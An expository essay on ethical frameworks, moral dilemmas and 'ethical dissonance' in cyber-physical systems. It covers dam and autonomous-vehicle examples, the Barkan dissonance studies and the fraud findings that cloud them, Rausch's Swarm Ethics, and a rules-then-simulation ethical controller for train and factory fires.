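# Conflicting ethical frameworks in cyber-physical systems: ethical dilemmas and ethical dissonance

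## Cyber-physical systems, ethical frameworks and moral dilemmas

A cyber-physical system uses computers and networks to sense and control physical things. Its software reads sensors, works out a response and operates a device such as a brake, a valve, a drug pump or a switch on a power line. Khargonekar and Sampath (2020), in *A Framework for Ethics in Cyber-Physical-Human Systems*, list manufacturing, energy, transport, defence and healthcare among the uses. Almost all of these systems involve people, and the term "cyber-physical-human system" covers the machines, the people and the society around them.

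A connected car is an everyday example of a cyber-physical system. Its software uses data from cameras and radar to steer and brake, which affects the passengers, the pedestrians ahead and the drivers behind. Another example is a smart electric grid, which matches wind and solar power that varies with the weather to what homes and factories are using at that minute.

Cyber-physical systems act on people, so people judge what the systems do, and their judgments may differ. An ethical framework is a set of principles for judging actions. A system's stakeholders (anyone who uses, makes, regulates or is affected by it) often apply different frameworks to it. This can lead to moral dilemmas, long studied by philosophers, in which an agent ought to do two things but can do only one. Some writers on these systems also describe ethical dissonance, a lasting inconsistency among the values, rules or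 conduct that apply to a person or system.

### Three frameworks at one floodgate

Imagine a dam whose controller can open a spillway gate. After days of rain, the reservoir is nearly full. If the gate stays shut, water may pour over the top and drown a village of two hundred. If the gate opens, the water will certainly drown one farmer downstream, whom nobody can reach in time.

Deontology judges an action by whether it follows a duty or rule. If the operating rule is never to release water onto an occupied house, the gate stays shut whatever the forecast for the village. A deontologist with a different list of duties could reach a different answer, so deontology gives little guidance until someone specifies the rules.

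Consequentialism judges an action by its expected results. If only deaths count, and a flood over the top would kill everyone in the village, opening the gate is better when the chance of that flood exceeds one in two hundred, so the verdict depends on the forecast.

The doctrine of double effect, rooted in medieval Catholic thought, falls between the two. It permits an act with a foreseen bad effect on four conditions: the act is not wrong in itself, the agent intends only the good effect, the bad effect is not the means to the good one, and the good is large enough to justify the bad. Opening the gate meets all four. Releasing the water saves the village, and would do so even if the farmhouse were empty, so the farmer's death is not the means. If the release could not lower the reservoir in time, but news of the farmer's death would frighten the villagers into leaving, the doctrine would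 forbid opening the gate. The act, the death and the lives saved would be the same, but the death would now be the means of saving the villagers. The doctrine still has defenders, including Melissa Moschella in the Journal of Ethics & Social Philosophy (2023).

An ethical framework can guide the software that controls a cyber-physical system or the engineers who decide what kind of system to build. Khargonekar and Sampath write mostly about the engineers. In their account, designers who take a duty-based view may have to protect privacy by limiting what a system can do, while those who take a consequentialist view consider how automation affects jobs.

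### The logic of a moral dilemma

*Moral Dilemmas*, Terrance McConnell's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the standard definition of a moral dilemma: an agent ought to do each of two things, can do either but not both, and neither duty overrides the other. The last condition excludes many cases. In Plato's *Republic*, Socrates asks whether one should return a borrowed weapon to a friend who has lost his mind. The duties conflict, but preventing harm clearly outweighs returning the weapon. Jean-Paul Sartre's example of a student is harder to exclude. The student wanted to join the Free French and avenge his brother, but he was also his mother's only consolation.

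Kant, Mill and Ross all assumed that an adequate ethical framework leaves no room for genuine dilemmas. A short argument supports this view. In it, O(A) means "the agent ought to do A" and C(A) means "the agent can do A".

1. O(A): the agent ought to do A.
2. O(B): the agent ought to do B.
3. Not C(A and B): the agent cannot do both.
4. If O(A) and O(B), then O(A and B). Duties combine; philosophers call this the agglomeration principle.
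5. So O(A and B), from lines 1, 2 and 4.
6. If O(A and B), then C(A and B). "Ought" implies "can".
7. So C(A and B), from lines 5 and 6, which contradicts line 3.

In the dam example, A is keeping the farmhouse dry and B is keeping the village dry. Lines 1 to 3 only describe the dilemma. Lines 4 and 6 are general principles that most people would accept without much thought, but at least one of these five lines must be rejected.

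Bernard Williams, who defended the reality of dilemmas in a 1965 essay, gave up line 4 (agglomeration), as did Bas van Fraassen. Williams argued that nobody aware of such a conflict thinks that he ought to do both things. "What he thinks is that he ought to do each of them" (quoted in Beirlaen, 2011, *Ethical Consistency and the Logic of Ought*). E. J. Lemmon and Roger Trigg, who also defended dilemmas, gave up line 6 instead, so that a duty can remain a duty when the agent cannot meet it. Those who deny that dilemmas are real, such as Earl Conee and Michael Zimmerman, keep both principles and conclude that lines 1, 2 and 3 are never true together.

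Williams's solution, rejecting agglomeration, also blocks some reasonable inferences. Beirlaen borrows an example from the logician John Horty: Smith's country requires him either to fight in the army or to do alternative service, and as a pacifist he ought not to fight. It seems to follow that Smith ought to do alternative service, but the proof combines his two duties and so fails without agglomeration. Beirlaen therefore combines duties only when the agent can fulfil both, which allows the conclusion about Smith but still blocks line 5. Machines seem to need a similar rule, since a car has to stay in its lane and under the speed limit at once, and those two duties rarely conflict.

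McConnell thinks that defenders of dilemmas should worry more about a different argument, which does not combine duties. If the agent cannot do both A and B, then doing B rules out A. If whatever an obligatory act necessarily brings with it is also obligatory, then the duty to do B implies a duty not to do A, so A is both required and forbidden. Neither Williams's move nor Beirlaen's repair helps here. Defenders usually reply that not everything an obligatory act brings about is itself obligatory.

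Those who deny that genuine moral dilemmas exist also face a hard case. In William Styron's novel *Sophie's Choice*, a guard at a Nazi camp makes a mother choose which of her two children will live, and tells her that both will die if she refuses. Ranking her duties cannot help, because she has the same duty to each child. Zimmerman answers that her duty is to save one or the other, which she can do. This answer seems natural when a rescuer can reach only one of two drowning strangers, but defenders of dilemmas find it less convincing when morality forbids every available act.

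### Conflicts that better information would settle

Many moral conflicts only seem unresolvable because the agent may lack a fact, misjudge the consequences, or fail to see which duty is weightier. *A Moral Argument Against Moral Dilemmas* (2013) excludes such cases from genuine dilemmas at the outset, even when the agent cannot know which act is right. Philosophers call these conflicts epistemic because they arise from limits in the agent's knowledge, and both those who believe in genuine dilemmas and those who don't agree that they exist. Some readers think Sartre's student faces a conflict of this kind, since the right choice would be clear if he knew for certain how much difference he would make against the Germans.

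An engineer can quickly check whether a dilemma comes from missing information or from conflicting ethical frameworks by asking what a perfect sensor would change. If the operators at the dam are torn because they cannot tell whether the rain will stop, a better forecast may end the argument. Better data will not resolve their disagreement if they already know exactly who will drown under each option, but one wants to follow the rule and the other wants to save the most lives.

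### Consistent rules that clash

Ruth Barcan Marcus argued in 1980 that a set of rules can produce dilemmas without contradicting itself. She defined a set of rules as consistent if there is some possible world in which people can obey all of them in all circumstances. For example, a defence lawyer must keep a client's secrets but also be candid with the court, including about the client's perjury. Every lawyer could do both in a world where clients never lie under oath, so the rules are consistent, even though they conflict in our world when a client does lie.

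McConnell accepts the logic but points out that it is little comfort to the lawyer. The same is true for the people who run the dam. "Never flood an occupied house" and "never let the reservoir overflow" are consistent in Marcus's sense, since both could be obeyed in a possible world with gentler weather. But the operators need to know whether any way of operating the gate would obey both rules in every storm this valley could get. If none would, the two rules form a rule conflict, which software can sometimes detect before such a storm happens.

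Ross objects to resolving conflicts by ranking the rules, because he thinks no fixed order is right every time. Preventing harm usually matters more than keeping a promise, but a serious promise may outweigh a slight harm. Alan Donagan preferred to build the exceptions into each rule, so that the fully stated rule always holds. Engineers do much the same when they add an "unless" clause, which requires them to think of the exceptions in advance.

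### Where the disagreement sits

The logic above concerns a single agent, and it fits a conflict within one controller. The dam's software might contain both a rule about occupied houses and a forecast of casualties, but it must send the gate a single command.

Disagreement among the stakeholders of one system is different, because the farmer, the villagers, the operating company and the regulator may each hold a framework with no internal conflict. Rao, Khandelwal and colleagues (2023), in *Ethical Reasoning over Moral Alignment*, call the underlying idea value pluralism. Several values may be equally correct and still conflict, and people who weigh them differently can resolve the same case in different and equally sound ways. Real disputes are often less symmetrical. Khargonekar and Sampath recount the internal ethics complaint that Curtis Ewbank, a senior engineer at Boeing, filed in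 2019 over the 737 Max airliner. Boeing had turned down an additional airspeed system while it was still developing the aircraft. By Ewbank's account, engineers had wanted to study the system, and an executive declined because of its possible cost and its effect on pilot training. Ewbank believed that the system could have reduced risks that contributed to two fatal crashes. This disagreement was among people and did not involve a conflict of duties within an aircraft computer.

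Separate systems in a network can also disagree, and giving every machine the same framework is not enough to prevent it. McConnell (1988) shows why in *Interpersonal Moral Conflicts*. Sally and Frank have each promised a daughter a particular doll, and the only shop in town has one left. Neither parent knows about the other. Both judge by foreseeable consequences and correctly conclude that they ought to buy the doll, but only one of them can, so one child goes without. This is not a logical contradiction, because the principles needed to derive one concern what a single agent ought to do and can do, and no single agent can choose "Sally buys it and Frank buys it".

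Naumov and Yew (2021) formalise such situations in *Ethical Dilemmas in Strategic Games*. In their example, four pedestrians are stuck on a highway in the path of two self-driving cars, a and b, which can no longer stop. Each car can pull left, go straight, or pull right into the bus beside it, which is bus c for car a and bus d for car b. The outcome depends on what both cars do.

| | b pulls left | b goes straight | b pulls right |
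|---|---|---|---|
| **a pulls left** | pedestrians die | passengers of a and b die | people in b and bus d die |
| **a goes straight** | passengers of a and b die | pedestrians die | people in b and bus d die |
| **a pulls right** | people in a and bus c die | people in a and bus c die | people in both cars and both buses die |

Under Naumov and Yew's definition, an agent faces a dilemma among a set of statements if each action available to it guarantees that a particular statement in the set will come true, and no smaller set has this property. Car a's dilemma is between two statements. If it pulls right, its own passengers and people in bus c are certain to die. If it does anything else, it is certain that the pedestrians will die, the two cars will collide, or car b will hit bus d.

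Each agent also has a limit on the cost it will accept, which allows agents with different ethical frameworks to be modelled in the same game. For a consequentialist, the cost of an action might be the number of deaths. For someone who holds that certain acts are always wrong, those acts have infinite cost. Naumov and Yew use the example of Christoph von Hugo, a Mercedes-Benz manager who said in 2016 that the company's future self-driving cars should first save the people inside them. If car a follows that policy, it will never pull right, since pulling right is certain to kill its passengers, and so it no longer has a dilemma. The dilemma of car b, which belongs to another company and has not itself been altered, also changes because a crash between car a and bus c is no longer possible.

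If the two cars decide together, they face one joint dilemma with four outcomes. The single-agent logic then applies again, because one person or system can choose the combined action. If both cars are Mercedes, the wording of the policy also matters. If the policy binds each car separately, the pair must choose between killing the pedestrians and colliding head-on. If it binds them as a fleet, the pedestrians die in every case. Naumov and Yew think von Hugo meant the policy to bind each car separately.

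The word "dilemma" has a different meaning here than in Williams or McConnell. It means a forced, conscious choice between outcomes, and the formalism does not require the agent to have a duty on each side. On this definition, adding a lever that leaves it to chance whether Alice or Bob dies removes the dilemma, which is strange because one of them still dies. The account explains how one system's policy changes another system's options better than it explains what either ought to do.

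### Three questions for a test

Tests of ethical behaviour in machines can answer at least three questions, and a good result on one tells us little about the others.

Rao and colleagues' standard for judging whether a language model follows its rules also applies to cyber-physical systems. They define a policy as a ranking of principles, and an output is consistent with the policy if it is a valid resolution of the case under that ranking. If the policy is too vague to decide the case, the right output is a statement that no resolution is possible. That is enough for a chatbot, but a physical system also needs a default for these cases because a floodgate, for example, has to be in some position.

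A tester can check whether the rules are consistent without running the machine, by searching for a situation in which no behaviour obeys every rule. The result depends on which situations the search includes. If the model of the valley leaves out severe storms, the search will find no conflict between the dam's two rules.

One question is whether the people affected accept the results. Khargonekar and Sampath quote the ethics commission of Germany's transport ministry, which asked how much dependence on complex technology "are we willing to accept" in return for safety, mobility and convenience. Only people can answer that, not a simulation. But their acceptance doesn't prove that the system acts rightly, since two hundred villagers might approve of a gate that drowns the farmer.

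The Mercedes policy shows how much the answers can differ. In Naumov and Yew's version, a car could always follow it, because they count only deaths above the unavoidable minimum, so at least one action always scores zero and is permitted. Mercedes withdrew the policy anyway, saying that German law does not permit a decision in favour of one person and against another.

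## What ethical dissonance means and how it differs from a dilemma

Writers use the term "ethical dissonance" in at least three ways. Psychologists use it for the discomfort of people whose conduct falls short of their own moral standards. Some engineers use it for conflicts that arise when people work with machines, and the essayist Katja Rausch uses it for many ethical frameworks existing side by side. All of them borrow from the American psychologist Leon Festinger, who published *A Theory of Cognitive Dissonance* in 1957.

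Cognitive dissonance is the tension people feel when their beliefs, attitudes or behaviour don't fit together. Festinger thought this tension pushes people to change one of the conflicting elements or add something that reconciles them. A smoker who knows that cigarettes cause cancer can quit, doubt the research, or decide that smoking keeps the weight off. In an experiment Festinger and James Carlsmith published in 1959, students did dull tasks and then told the next participant that the tasks were enjoyable. Students paid $1 for this lie later rated the tasks more highly than those paid $20. Festinger argued that $20 was enough to justify the lie but $1 was not, so the students paid $1 changed their opinion of the tasks instead.

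The theory is less well established than its fame suggests. Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024), in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, repeated a test of this general type in many laboratories, and the replication failed. Sleegers (2024), in *When replication fails what to conclude and not to conclude*, replies to critics that the team examined one major way of testing the theory and did not set out to disprove it.

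### A misdeed and a moral self-image

Barkan, Ayal and Ariely (2015), in *Ethical dissonance, justifications, and moral behavior*, treat ethical dissonance as a clash between a person's moral self-image and the temptation to gain from wrongdoing. The person may feel it before or after the act. An accountant who pads her expenses might feel it while she fills in the form, or a week later when a colleague praises her honesty.

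An earlier definition, from Barkan, Ayal and colleagues (2012) in *The Pot Calling the Kettle Black*, covers only the time after the act. They define ethical dissonance as an inconsistency between one's unethical behaviour and the need to keep a moral self-image. They argue that it deserves its own name because ordinary dissonance can come from acting against one's values, from a threat to one's integrity, or from breaking a social norm, while wrongdoing usually involves all three at once. They also note that people can lose their jobs or freedom if their wrongdoing comes out. Their opening example is a dean of admissions at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who was strict with applicants who lied on their résumés. She resigned when it emerged that she had invented degrees of her own.

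Neither the dean nor the accountant faces a moral dilemma, which requires two duties. The accountant has only one duty, and she knows what it is, but she is tempted not to do it.

### The six studies of 2012

Barkan and colleagues tested whether people who cannot deny their own wrongdoing behave like the dean, judging others more harshly and presenting themselves as more virtuous. In each of six studies, some participants spent a few minutes writing about something unethical they had done and regretted. In most of the studies, they knew they would shred the page afterwards. Others wrote about something else, such as a good deed or an ordinary evening. Everyone then answered questions about how other people behave or ought to behave.

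| Study | Participants | Question | After recalling own misdeed | Comparison groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 141 students | How likely are you to hire a candidate who hints at access to other firms' classified files? (1–9) | 2.06 | 3.41 (good deed), 3.71 (ordinary evening), 3.53 (unpleasant event) |
| 2 | 152 students | How likely are you to encourage a friend to act dishonestly? (1–9) | 3.00 | 4.08 (good deed), 4.16 (ordinary evening) |
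| 3 | 68 students | How likely are people you know to commit everyday misconduct? (1–7) | 5.15 | 4.64 (good deed) |
| 4 | 158 adults | How wrong is a student's dishonest act? (1–9) | 6.62 | 5.89 (misdeed of someone close), 5.60 (misdeed of a stranger) |
| 5 | 156 adults | How likely are people you know to commit everyday misconduct? (1–7) | 4.04 | 3.18 (personal failure), 3.16 (other dissonance) |
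| 6 | 128 students | How likely are people you know to commit everyday misconduct? (1–7) | 5.44 (secret, no excuse) | 4.45 to 4.69 (excuse invited, page handed in, or both) |

The later studies tested rival explanations. In study 4, thinking about a misdeed made participants stricter only when the misdeed was their own, which counts against the idea that thinking about any misdeed has this effect. A friend's misdeed had no more effect than a stranger's, although Barkan and colleagues had expected it to have some. In study 6, participants became harsher only when they had no excuse and expected the page to stay secret. The effect disappeared when they had to hand the folded page to the experimenter or when the instructions invited them to explain themselves.

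Study 5 matters most for the definition because it is supposed to separate ethical dissonance from other kinds of dissonance. Its comparison group wrote about betraying their own principles in "ethically neutral" ways. One suggested example was believing in environmental causes but driving to campus when public transport was free, which many environmentalists would call an ethical failing. The study may therefore have compared serious misdeeds with mild ones, and nobody can check because the participants shredded their accounts. All six studies also rely on questionnaires, so we cannot know from them whether the harsher judges behaved any better afterwards.

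A larger reason for caution is that two of the paper's four authors, Francesca Gino and Dan Ariely, also co-wrote a paper on whether signing a form at the top makes people more honest. The journal PNAS retracted that paper in September 2021. Nina Mazar, another of its authors, notes on Many Co-Authors that several attempts to replicate its studies also failed.

In 2023, the research blog Data Colada published evidence of fraud in four of Gino's papers, including the one about signing forms (Joe, Leif and Uri, 2026). Journals have retracted all four, and Harvard fired her after an investigation found data tampering. The 2026 post, *Data Falsificada #5*, presents evidence of fraud in another paper, from 2011. The bloggers compared the published data with an earlier file from a research assistant and found that the main measurement differed for 29 of 159 participants. In August 2026, Uri, Joe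 and Leif concluded in *Artificial Deadlines (Part 1)* that someone had tampered with the data behind a 2002 paper about deadlines by Ariely and Klaus Wertenbroch. Ariely had earlier argued that the files in question might not be the actual data. He and Wertenbroch have since asked the journal to retract the paper.

None of this proves anything about the six studies, but their data can't be used to clear them either. Many Co-Authors, an online project, asked Gino's co-authors where the data for their joint papers came from and publishes their unvetted answers. In its entry on the 2012 paper, *Living #98*, Barkan and Shahar Ayal say that Gino took part in collecting the data for all six studies, while Ariely says he doesn't know. All three say that they never had the raw data and that no data are available for reproducing the results. In April 2026 the PubMed record of *The pot calling the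 kettle black* showed no retraction notice. Yvonne27Jin's GitHub page for a thesis project to replicate the paper, *Barkan_etal_2012_replication*, gives no results.

Barkan defends the finding and still studies it. In her statement for Many Co-Authors, she cites work by Jessica Kennedy and Maurice Schweitzer, who found that people who accuse others of unethical behaviour gain trust. That would explain why a guilty person might want to accuse others, but it does not show that remembering one's own guilt leads to such accusations, as the six studies were meant to establish. Until someone repeats those studies with open data, the numbers in the table deserve little weight. The definition can still hold without them, since people do sometimes fall short of their own standards and feel bad about it.

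### Dissonance between people and machines

Engineers took up Festinger's idea for a different purpose. Vanderhaegen and Carsten (2017), in *Can dissonance engineering improve risk analysis of human-machine systems?*, define a dissonance as a conflict between pieces of knowledge, among which they count beliefs, viewpoints, intentions and behaviour. They also draw on cindynics, a French science of danger associated with Georges-Yves Kervern, which studies inconsistencies between people or groups. On this view, a dissonance can occur between a driver and a car, or between the people who design a machine and those who use it, as well as within one person.

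Designers and users often disagree about risk because they face it at different times. A designer assesses a machine before anyone uses it, adds guards and procedures, and accepts whatever small risk is left. The user has to deal with that remaining risk when something goes wrong, however improbable it was, perhaps without a procedure or training for it. Vanderhaegen and Carsten add that an event that seemed incredible when the machine was new may become probable after years of operation.

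They adapt four responses to dissonance from Festinger, any of which may relieve the discomfort, and illustrate them with an industrial rotary press. A worker is used to reaching into the press while it runs at high speed, and someone warns that this is very dangerous. The worker can ignore the warning by saying, "No, it is not proved", or accept it but add a justification, such as, "It is true but I like taking risks". The worker can also play the warning down, for example by putting the chance of an accident at one in a billion. The fourth response, and the only one that keeps the worker away from the danger, is to revise the old belief and stop touching the press when it is running fast.

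The right response depends on the case, since some warnings are mistaken. Vanderhaegen and Carsten therefore propose a risk analysis that weighs the benefits of a change in knowledge against its acceptable losses and its unacceptable dangers. People integrate the new knowledge if the risks are acceptable, and otherwise reject it or limit its influence. The weakness is that somebody has to decide which losses are acceptable. A worker on piece rates and a safety inspector could follow the same procedure at the rotary press and reach different answers.

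Dissonance can also do some good. In British trials, drivers spent four months with a device that held the car to the speed limit unless they overrode it. Their average score, on a scale where negative numbers mean an intention to obey the limit, went from −0.90 before the device was switched on to −1.14 at the end of the four months, and to −1.28 after it was switched off. Vanderhaegen and Carsten suggest that people under pressure to comply may bring their attitudes into line with their new behaviour. The drivers may also have found that keeping to the limit added little time to their journeys. In a similar French project, cautious drivers associated the device with safety and peace of mind, while drivers who enjoyed danger saw it as a constraint. The device worked the same way for both groups, so their disagreement was about the purpose of driving.

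Vanderhaegen and Carsten's most detailed example is a car with cruise control on a wet road. Aquaplaning happens when a film of water lifts the tyres off the road. The driver has learned two rules for it: do not brake, and do not accelerate. Later the driver gets a car with cruise control and learns more rules, including these:

- To deactivate the cruise control, brake.
- If the car is going slower than the chosen speed, the cruise control makes the engine speed up.

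The combined list contains two contradictions. A driver who starts to aquaplane wants to turn off the cruise control, but the habitual way to do so is to brake, which drivers should avoid while aquaplaning. The driver also knows not to accelerate, but the cruise control may do so if the car has slowed. Although cruise control makes ordinary driving easier, it makes the rare case of aquaplaning more dangerous.

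The same list of rules also lets the driver turn the cruise control off with a button. Pressing it satisfies both of the old rules, so the two sets of rules do not form a rule conflict in the strict sense. But a frightened driver may not think of the button in time. Vanderhaegen and Carsten compared the rules on paper, which shows that the contradiction exists but not how often drivers encounter it.

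Vanderhaegen (2021), in *Weak Signal-Oriented Investigation of Ethical Dissonance Applied to Unsuccessful Mobility Experiences*, adds "ethical" to the term "dissonance" to describe conflicts between beliefs or behaviours that affect "ethical factors such as normality or conformity". He starts from weak signals, which are faint early signs that something is wrong, such as one person's account of a bad experience with a machine. He turns these accounts into scenarios and asks other people to assess them. One example concerns people who cannot travel independently because they misunderstand how a system works. Two others concern safety systems, such as driver assistance, that may create danger.

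This approach can catch problems that accident statistics miss, because an engineer can act on a near miss before anyone is hurt. But a scenario that other people find credible may still be very rare. The definition is also so broad that it is hard to tell what makes a dissonance ethical. Normality and conformity concern whether behaviour fits a norm, and many norms have little to do with morality. The driver-assistance cases clearly qualify as ethical because someone could get hurt and the system's sellers promised safety.

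In automated driving, the norms themselves can conflict. Vanderhaegen and Carsten describe a car that leaves a safe gap of two seconds to the vehicle in front. Other drivers keep cutting into the gap, and the person in the automated car feels that it is slipping backwards through the traffic and may want it to follow more closely. The authorities recommend the longer gap but most of the surrounding drivers ignore them, and this conflict is present on every journey, even when nothing goes wrong.

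### Rausch's many coexisting ethics

Katja Rausch (2023), founder of the House of Ethics, argues in *From “Ethical Dilemma” to “Ethical Dissonance” in Cyber Physical Times* that the moral dilemma is becoming outdated. She describes a dilemma as a conflict between two equally appealing options, such as the choice between love and honour in Pierre Corneille's plays. She thinks this picture suited a world in which a single person decided alone. People now act through phones, wearables, implants and networks, so a decision emerges from many connected parts. In her account, ethics has also moved from absolute authorities towards pluralism over the same period. She concludes that many options, including conflicting ones, now coexist, and calls this condition ethical dissonance. She also doubts that MIT's Moral Machine, which uses trolley problems to study self-driving cars, is the right tool for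 such a world.

Part of the argument rests on a narrow idea of a dilemma. A dilemma needs at least two conflicting duties, but it can have three options or thirty. The two self-driving cars in Naumov and Yew's example had nine combinations of moves and still faced a dilemma. Connecting more people and devices to a decision adds options and opinions, but it doesn't guarantee that any of the options satisfies everyone.

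Rausch takes the idea of inconsistency from Festinger and quotes his view that people try to reduce it. But she expects people to get used to dissonance, much as they have got used to lifelike robots, and thinks that living with contradictory beliefs can make them more resilient. That may be true of some people, but it differs from Festinger's theory, in which dissonance matters because people find it hard to live with.

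Her other main source is the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster, who proposed an ethical imperative: "Act always so as to increase the number of choices." The reason, as Rausch explains it, is that people with more options are less able to escape responsibility by saying they had no choice. This is quite good advice for designers. A railway that builds an extra siding gives its controllers somewhere to put a broken-down train, which may spare them a hard decision later. But the imperative does not help anyone choose among the options, and von Foerster's point about responsibility assumes that somebody does choose.

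Rausch recommends making the choice through Swarm Ethics, a collective and decentralised approach she developed with Daniele Proverbio, an expert on complex systems. It is modelled on swarm intelligence, the way animals such as birds or fish coordinate without a leader. Members of a swarm avoid bumping into each other, and Rausch thinks moral options can do the same: "Multiple possibles cannot collide but gently mesh." Swarm Ethics is her own trademarked method, and the essay promotes it. She reports no experiment and doesn't describe a procedure for a group with conflicting values to reach a decision.

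### One train and one brake

Suppose a passenger on a driverless train has collapsed and an ambulance is waiting at the next station. A camera then shows someone climbing onto the track ahead. The train ought to get the passenger to the ambulance without delay, and it ought to stop for the person on the track, but it cannot do both.

Sometimes a compromise is possible. The train might creep forward at walking pace, ready to stop at once, and reach the platform a few minutes late. If that is good enough for the passenger and safe for the person on the track, there was no dilemma. If the passenger will die within those minutes, creeping forward fails them just as stopping does. Connecting the train to more sensors, passengers and control rooms would not change this, because whatever their input, the train has one position on one track. Birds in a flock can avoid collisions because each has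 its own wings and room to turn, but a single brake cannot carry out two conflicting commands at once.

Rausch has a good reply, although she does not spell it out. Requirements can coexist across people and over time even when the individual actions they call for cannot. A railway can keep both of its rules, to hurry for the sick and to stop for people on the track, for decades without having to choose between them. Two cities can run their trains under different policies, and one city can change its policy after an accident. Passengers who want more cameras for safety can share a carriage with passengers who want fewer for privacy, and neither group has to persuade the other. This is probably the most charitable reading of Rausch's claim that "Yes, No and Maybe exist in conjunction".

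On this reading, she is right that the people around a machine usually disagree without any emergency, a point the study of dilemmas tends to neglect. A designer who waits for an emergency before addressing these disagreements is acting late. But this reading also gives up the claim that options cannot conflict. The railway's two rules are compatible in practice only because the railway rarely has to deal with a sick passenger and a person on the track at the same time.

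### A working distinction

The following working distinction between dissonance and dilemma does not appear in this form in any of these sources. Ethical dissonance is an ongoing inconsistency among the values, rules and expectations that people apply to a system, or between these and what the system regularly does. It exists even when no dilemma arises. A moral dilemma is a particular occasion when the system must act but cannot do everything it ought to do.

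The definition of dissonance leaves out the discomfort that psychologists emphasize. A train's computer feels no tension between its rules, but its designers and operators may, and they can respond like the worker at the rotary press. An operator who learns that two safety rules conflict can deny the conflict, justify it, call it a one-in-a-billion event, or rewrite the rules.

Dissonance often exists without a dilemma. The cruise control and the aquaplaning rules conflict whenever the car is in use, yet even on a flooded road the driver can obey both by pressing the off button. The passenger and the authorities may disagree for years about the two-second gap, but no dilemma arises for the car if its makers have decided that safety takes priority over impatience.

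A dilemma can also arise with hardly any dissonance. In *Sophie's Choice*, nobody disputes the mother's duty to either child, so there is no conflict between ethical frameworks to resolve in advance.

People can deal with dissonance ahead of time by negotiating, rewriting rules or adding equipment, such as a fence that keeps people off the track. The system has to resolve a dilemma before the train arrives, so it must already have a ranking, a calculation or a default. Resolving a dilemma may not resolve the dissonance. The Mercedes policy of saving the people inside the car first would have determined what the car did, but it still conflicted with German law.

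The distinction is least clear for systems that act continuously. Suppose half the passengers in a carriage want it warmer and half want it cooler. Their disagreement is ongoing, but the system must also choose a heating setting every minute. Few people would call this a moral dilemma, because leaving a passenger slightly chilly does them little wrong. If one of the passengers is a newborn baby or has a heart condition, however, choosing the temperature may be a real moral dilemma.

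## A burning train and a burning factory: rules first, then consequences

A machine that may face a moral dilemma needs a decision method in place beforehand. In *Engineering ethical behaviors in autonomous industrial cyber-physical human systems*, Trentesaux and Karnouskos (2021) propose an "ethical controller" that applies rules first, then compares likely consequences if the rules don't settle the choice. They illustrate it with two simulated fires, one on a driverless train in a tunnel and one in an automated factory.

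They combine deontology and consequentialism because each makes up for a weakness in the other. A rule settles in advance what the machine should do, which helps a court decide who is responsible after an accident. But nobody can write a rule for every situation, and two rules may contradict each other. Forecasting consequences works better in unexpected situations, but it can lead to decisions that society won't accept, and the decision may depend on how far ahead the forecast extends.

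Some rules also leave more undecided than the people who wrote them realise. Under the rule "Emergency stop in case of fire", a train driver still has to decide where to stop, because passengers can't easily escape from a high bridge or a tunnel.

### The controller's three strategies

The controller starts by classifying the situation, which means matching an event, such as a fire alarm, and the current state of the machine against a list that its designers prepared. It then follows one of three strategies:

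- **Ordinary safety control** applies when nothing ethical is at stake. A filter keeps commands within safe limits, for example by capping the train's speed.
- **Rules backed by simulation** apply when the designers foresaw the situation and it carries an ethical risk. If the rules allow several actions, the controller simulates them and picks the one with the best outcome. If the rules allow none, it looks for the least harmful action.
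- **Simulation alone** applies when the controller doesn't recognise the situation. It simulates a short list of default behaviours and picks the best.

The simulations run on a digital twin, a live model of the physical system that takes in data from its sensors. The train's twin includes the tunnel, the condition of the train and the position of each passenger, so the controller can test several stopping places before choosing one for the real train. *Norms, Values, and other Ethical Constructs* (2026) compares judging by consequences to closed-loop control, in which a machine measures its results and corrects itself. The correction comes late when the results appear only after the act. On the train, it would come after passengers had died, so the controller has to rely on the twin's forecast.

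Before acting on a simulated result, the controller logs how it reached the decision and the data it used. Investigators can use the log to work out who was responsible. Designers can review a new situation and add it to the list for a whole fleet, so a choice that one train made by simulation may become a rule for the others. Trentesaux and Karnouskos want the controller to rely on simulation alone as rarely as possible.

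### Where to stop a burning train

Driverless trains already run in cities and airports, but they are less common on main lines and often still in trials there, according to *R2DATO WP32* (Europe's Rail, 2026). In the simulated case, a fire breaks out on a driverless train carrying 90 passengers through a tunnel. The designers have given the train three rules for where to stop, and the twin simulates each one.

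| Stopping place | People saved | Casualties |
|---|---|---|
| Immediately, inside the tunnel | 63 | 27 |
| At the end of the tunnel | 84 | 6 |
| 300 metres beyond the tunnel | 83 | 7 |

If the train stops immediately, the doors open and the passengers look for safe spots in the tunnel while the fire spreads. If it keeps going, the fire spreads through a closed train, but the passengers can move to the doors and get out somewhere safer. The controller chooses to stop at the end of the tunnel, where the simulation gives the fewest casualties.

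The figure of 21 lives saved comes from comparing this choice with an immediate stop, which is a weak baseline. The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) No 1303/2014* (2014), which covers safety in railway tunnels, describes what a burning train should do: "Whenever possible the train leaves the tunnel." If appropriate, it may instead stop at an evacuation point inside. Trentesaux and Karnouskos note that human drivers already look for the best place to stop. Compared with a driver who gets the train out of the tunnel, the controller might save one more passenger or none.

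### Two fires and three exits

The factory case tests simulation alone. Two fires start at the same time, perhaps because of sabotage or an electrical overload, but the designers had planned for only one. Thirty-seven workers are inside. The controller has four default behaviours, all of which include sounding the alarm.

| Default behaviour | People saved | Casualties |
|---|---|---|
| Open all doors and give no directions | 28 | 9 |
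| Send everyone to the west exit | 32 | 5 |
| Send everyone to the east exit | 12 | 25 |
| Send everyone to the north exit | 21 | 16 |

Without directions, the workers head for the nearest exit, even if a fire is about to cut it off. The controller has the locations of both fires and sends everyone west.

Even here, the designers limit the controller's choices. Each directed option sends all the workers to the same exit. It might be better to send those beside the north door north and everyone else west, but the controller can't choose that plan because it isn't on the list.

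### What the fixed order decides in advance

Ranking frameworks in a fixed order works like alphabetical order, where the second letters of two words matter only if the first letters match. On the train, the controller compares casualty counts only among the actions that the rules allow. This makes its decisions fairly easy to explain, but the designer has already settled any conflict between the frameworks by choosing which rules to write.

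Suppose the train could also lock the burning coach with two passengers inside, which would save the other 88. If the designer has written a rule against locking people in with a fire, the twin never simulates this option and six people die at the end of the tunnel. If the designer didn't think of such a rule, the controller locks the coach. The controller doesn't weigh the rule against the four extra lives in either case.

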